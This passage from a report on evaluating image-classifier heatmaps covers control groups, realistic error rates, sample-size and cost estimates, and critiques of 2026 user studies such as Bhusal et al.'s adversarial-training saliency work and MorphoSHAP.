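The bird test needs a group that sees the label and score without a heatmap. Otherwise the company could credit the heatmap with helping people notice errors they would have noticed anyway, or blame it for trust they already had. Buçinca and colleagues also included a group with no AI, which is needed to find out whether the advice itself helps.

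A third group should see an uninformative heatmap, such as a map of the whole bird made without the classifier, to test whether any benefit comes from information about the classifier. This control heatmap has to look believable. If people reject labels because the map is poor, as Nguyen and colleagues' participants apparently did, a random or badly drawn control could make the real heatmap look better than it is.

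Before the test, someone who knows birds should check whether any of the model's apparent errors are correct answers that the dataset mislabeled, so that participants who accept those answers aren't counted as overreliant. The same person can also sort the real errors into look-alikes, background errors and other types. A heatmap could expose background errors but make look-alike errors more convincing, and an average over all errors could hide that difference.

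The share of wrong labels in the test should be close to what users will encounter, because that share determines whether greater suspicion raises or lowers accuracy. It may also change how people judge the labels, as in Ford and colleagues' digit experiments. The company should report how many right labels and how many wrong labels people accepted, since overall accuracy can stay the same even when both numbers change.

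A realistic error rate makes the test larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between accepting 60% and 50% of wrong labels, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

answers about wrong labels. If each person judges 40 photos and 10% of the labels are wrong, that takes 96 people per group. Testing three equally common types of error separately would take three times as many. These are minimum figures, because they treat answers from the same person as independent. Shen and Huang had only 90 answers per condition for background errors in their second experiment.

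Such a test is still affordable. Xuan and colleagues paid each participant $6.10 for about 15 minutes. At that rate, three groups of 96 people would cost about $1,800, and three groups of 288 about $5,300, before the recruitment site's fees.

If the company also wants to know whether people can predict the classifier's answers, the wrong options in the test must be plausible. For a misidentified sparrow, they should be other small brown birds, such as the species with the next-highest scores. With random options, people can succeed just by picking the one that most resembles the image, as in Dujmović and colleagues' experiment.

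Xuan and colleagues recommend adding questions that people can't answer from the explanation. For a heatmap, one could be "Would the classifier change its answer if the beak were hidden?", with "cannot tell from this heatmap" as an option. Without such questions, someone who reads far too much into the heatmap could seem to understand it.

### Ratings and performance

The company can use ratings to learn whether people would use the heatmaps, but ratings can't replace measurements of performance. In the Explanation Navigator experiment, people who had learned the limits of the list of contributions understood the list better but rated it as less detailed. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted the same biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

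Some papers that introduce new methods still rely on ratings. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tried to get clearer heatmaps by using adversarial training, which trains a classifier on images altered to fool it, and adding a step that smooths the network's internal grids. They then showed 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision heatmaps of 20 small images from each of three classifiers. The students rated, from 1 to 5, whether the heatmap gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

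| Training | Enough information | Trust | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.08 | 2.02 | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 80.5% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.8% |

The ratings cover images from CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures, and accuracy fell similarly on both. The students therefore put more trust in classifications by the networks that made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images. Those networks do better on images altered to fool them, where smoothing with adversarial training got 53.9% of the CIFAR-10 photos right and normal training got only 4.8%. The students found the new heatmaps clearer, but they rated single classifications, and Bhusal and colleagues did not measure whether they trusted the right ones, so the study does not show that the heatmaps helped anyone detect an error.

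*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) measured people's performance, but not their understanding of the classifier. The method divides a photo into shapes, such as circles and long thin regions, and estimates how much each contributes to the label. In the user study, 43 people saw only the most important part of an ImageNet photo, according to one of four methods, and chose the object from four classes or "not sure". Every method revealed the same area to make the comparison fair.

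| Method | Object identified | Chosen as the best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | Not reported |

The difference between Grad-CAM and MorphoSHAP could easily be due to chance, because there were only a little over 200 answers for each method. Yet people chose MorphoSHAP as the best explanation four times as often as Grad-CAM, so we can't learn much from their preferences about which map was more useful for the task.

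The researchers call the task forward simulation, but they scored people's answers against the true object rather than the classifier's label. This rewards any method that reveals the object. If a classifier labelled a snowy scene "shovel" because of the snow, a faithful map would reveal only snow, and participants would fail to identify the actual object. The preference question had a similar bias. Prabhakaran and colleagues told people the correct class and asked them to favour maps that marked the relevant pixels without covering too much, which invites people to choose the map closest to the one they would have drawn.

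Other papers from 2026 come closer to the protocol. Tomczyk and colleagues reported wrong predictions separately, and Tredowicz and colleagues scored people against the classifier's answers, but neither study had a group that saw no explanations.
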